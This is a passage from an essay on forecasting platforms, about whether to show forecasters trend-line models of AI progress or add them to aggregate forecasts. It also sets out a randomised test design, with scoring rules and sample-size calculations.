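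Platforms could include a trend in their aggregate forecasts without changing their question pages. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus produces aggregate forecasts with the help of machine learning. Besides its community median, Metaculus has published a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result toward the extremes. A trend model's forecast could be another input to such a formula.

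Berger and colleagues tested another way to combine independent answers, in which a second person makes the final decision when the first person and the machine disagree. If people and the machine are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right 78% of the time, which matches a majority vote of three people with fewer human answers.

The method beat the three-person vote on all six existing datasets it was applied to, including 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. It won by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on every dataset, so the human decisions contributed less than you would think from the comparison with voting. The method doesn't apply directly to questions whose answers are numbers.

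### Can forecasters judge the model better than a formula?

The best reply to the arithmetical argument is that forecasters don't give every model the same weight. They may know that a benchmark has faulty problems, or that a developer has paused training, and give the trend line less weight on that question only. A platform that mixes in the model at a fixed weight can't make these adjustments.

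Suppose a crowd's forecasts are 20 points too low on each of two questions, while the model is exactly right on one and 40 points too low on the other. The table gives the average squared error over both questions.

| Weight on the model | Good model | Bad model | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 400 |
| Fixed by the platform | 14% | 14% | 408 |
| Chosen by forecasters who can tell the difference | 28% | 0% | 304 |

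The average weight is 14% in both of the last two rows, but that weight helps only if forecasters put it on the right question. SAGE's more skilled volunteers did this to some extent. In the 2019 trial, showing people the models also seemed to help the crowd more than adding the models afterwards (a gain of 6% against 2% to 3%), though neither gain was statistically significant.

However, it is hard to know when to trust a model. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of the questions and data that would predict whether the model or the crowd would do better, and found no clear relationship. The program they trained to flag poor model forecasts was even less useful for predicting when a model would beat the crowd's best forecast. Given one question where the model beat that forecast and one where it did not, the program would correctly pick the first about 60% of the time. Forecasters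 might be better at judging when to trust a model because they can read the news, but nobody has shown that they are.

A platform can get some of the benefits of both showing and withholding the trend line by asking people for their own forecast first, then showing the line and asking how much weight it deserves on this question. It could use the typical weight people give to combine the line with their forecasts. Forecasters would then contribute their judgment of the line while their original forecasts stayed independent of it.

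A platform that shows forecasters the model and also adds it to the aggregate counts it twice. If forecasters give the model 14% weight and the platform then gives it another 14%, its total weight is 1 − 0.86 × 0.86, or 26%. That could be a good weight, but the platform should choose it deliberately. Hiding the trend line doesn't fully prevent double counting, because many AI specialists already know METR's chart and their forecasts may include some of the trend.

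### Designing a test

A randomised test could settle much of this. In the forum discussion, the LEAP author wrote that the team was already building tests of framing into the panel. A test of trend lines could use four groups:

| Group | What the page holds | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | Latest value and past data | Comparison, and independent forecasts for the platform to combine with a model |
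| Single line | The same chart with one fitted line | The effect of a default display |
| Several lines | The same chart with three lines and their past errors | Whether more information beats a simple default |
| Revision | The chart, then a line after the first answer | How far each person moves |

The organisers can test combining afterwards without a separate group, because they can calculate the result from the chart group's answers. They could test a model on request with a fifth group, but each added group leaves fewer people in the others.

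The organisers should assign people at random within bands of past accuracy, so that the groups are less likely to differ in ability, as the groups in the 2018 trial seem to have done. They also have to keep the groups from seeing each other's answers. SAGE's question pages had a comments thread and charts of the crowd's consensus, and a single comment mentioning the line would contaminate the chart group.

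Within the single-line group, the platform could show different people different reasonable lines. On LEAP's time-horizon question, METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2024 gave forecasts of 3.7 and 10.9 hours. If people who saw the higher line answered one hour higher on average, the line would have moved their answers by about 14% of the gap between the two forecasts. Comparing these groups gives a cleaner estimate of influence than comparing a page with a line to a page without one, because everyone sees the same kind of page.

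The questions should cover long, steady series, benchmarks with scores in the middle of the scale, new benchmarks with scores near zero, and measures of adoption. Some should have no data series. The groups see identical pages on those questions, so any large difference between them would show that the groups weren't alike. The organisers should leave out questions whose answers come from the panel. LEAP plans to settle some questions by asking panelists for their best estimate on the closing date, and a trend line that influenced the forecasts could influence those estimates too.

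Accuracy of the aggregate forecast should be the main outcome, chosen before the test begins. The spread of forecasts, the size of revisions and the accuracy of individuals would help explain the result. For yes/no questions, the Brier score works. For numerical questions, LEAP asks each person for three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. It scores each value with a rule that penalises misses unequally:

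- if the outcome is above the forecast, the penalty is *q* × (outcome − forecast)
- if the outcome is below the forecast, the penalty is (1 − *q*) × (forecast − outcome)

Here *q* is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Suppose the time horizon turns out to be 8 hours. Someone who answered 2.5, 3.4 and 5 hours for these three quantiles gets 1.4 + 2.3 + 2.25, or about 5.9. Someone who answered 3, 4.5 and 9 hours gets 1.25 + 1.75 + 0.25, or 3.25, which is better. For quantities that grow by doubling, the organisers should apply the rule to the number of doublings, so that one question with a huge outcome doesn't dominate the results. They should also score the trend line the same way, to see whether people's forecasts improve on it.

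The quality of people's reasons is harder to measure. LEAP already collects written explanations, has people and language models judge them, and gives prizes for the best. In a test, the judges shouldn't know which page a forecaster saw, so someone would have to remove any mention of the trend line from the explanations first. A useful measure would be whether people who depart from the trend give a specific reason, such as a known fault in a benchmark, or only a feeling that growth can't last.

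### How many questions a test needs

Accuracy is difficult to test because each question gives only one outcome, however many people answer it. In the 2019 trial, the best SAGE aggregate beat the control group's by *d* = 0.126. Suppose this is the average difference between two crowds on the same question, divided by the spread of those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs

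((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.126)² ≈ 494 resolved questions

The trial itself had 398, which would have given it a chance of about 71%.

The true number may be smaller. Benjamin and colleagues describe *d* as a standardised difference between means, so they may have divided by the spread of the scores and not of the differences. Two crowds often do well or badly on the same questions, and the more closely their scores agree, the easier it is to see a small difference between them. If *d* refers to the spread of the scores, the requirement depends on the correlation between the two crowds' scores:

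| Correlation between the crowds' scores | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 989 |
| 0.5 | 494 |
| 0.8 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 99 |

Other considerations increase the number of questions needed. The SAGE gain came mostly from a larger crowd and a better formula, so showing people a model probably has a smaller effect. If the effect is 60% as large, a test that needed 494 questions would need nearly 1,400. AI questions are also related to each other, because one strong model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. If questions come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, a test that needed 494 independent questions would need about 1,800.

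LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it would take more than seven years to ask 494, and many of its questions don't close until 2030 or later. But a trend line that corrected a large shared bias would have a much larger effect than anything SAGE found. If *d* were 0.5, 32 independent questions would be enough.

A tournament could get answers sooner by asking every month about the next month's benchmark records, data-centre capacity or number of AI papers. Forty questions a month would give 480 in a year. But a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by only about 10% in one month, so people who see the latest value will already be close without a trend line. Over three months it grows by about 35%, which leaves more room for a trend line to improve forecasts. Even then, the results would be weak evidence about forecasts for 2030.

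Repeating questions with the same people also helps. LEAP asked about AI's long-term impact in its first and eighth surveys, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both. A platform could show each person a trend line on half of the questions and only a chart on the other half, so that differences in skill would matter less. Someone who has seen METR's line on one question will remember it on the next, so each person should see the line on all of a group of related questions or on none of them. Repetition reduces the noise from people, but ten questions about the same time horizon still depend on the same few AI models.

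The organisers can measure how much a trend line shifts forecasts before outcomes are known. Suppose forecasts of the time horizon have a spread of one doubling, and random halves of a group see the 3.7-hour and 10.9-hour lines. If forecasters moved 14% of the way toward the line they saw, the two halves' averages would differ by about 0.22 doublings. Detecting that difference takes roughly 330 people in each half, and LEAP's public sample has about 1,400. The expert panel is smaller, but it could reach the same precision over several questions.

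Once the organisers know how strongly a trend line pulls forecasts towards it, they can estimate its effect on accuracy from past records, because the crowd's new error is a weighted average of its old error and the model's. They would need the errors of earlier crowds that saw no line, and the errors that a fixed rule would have made on the same questions. The estimate would miss some effects, because people may use a line differently when they have a good reason to doubt it. The organisers would still have to check for this in a test with resolved questions, but the test could be much smaller and concentrate on the questions where the crowd and the line disagree most.
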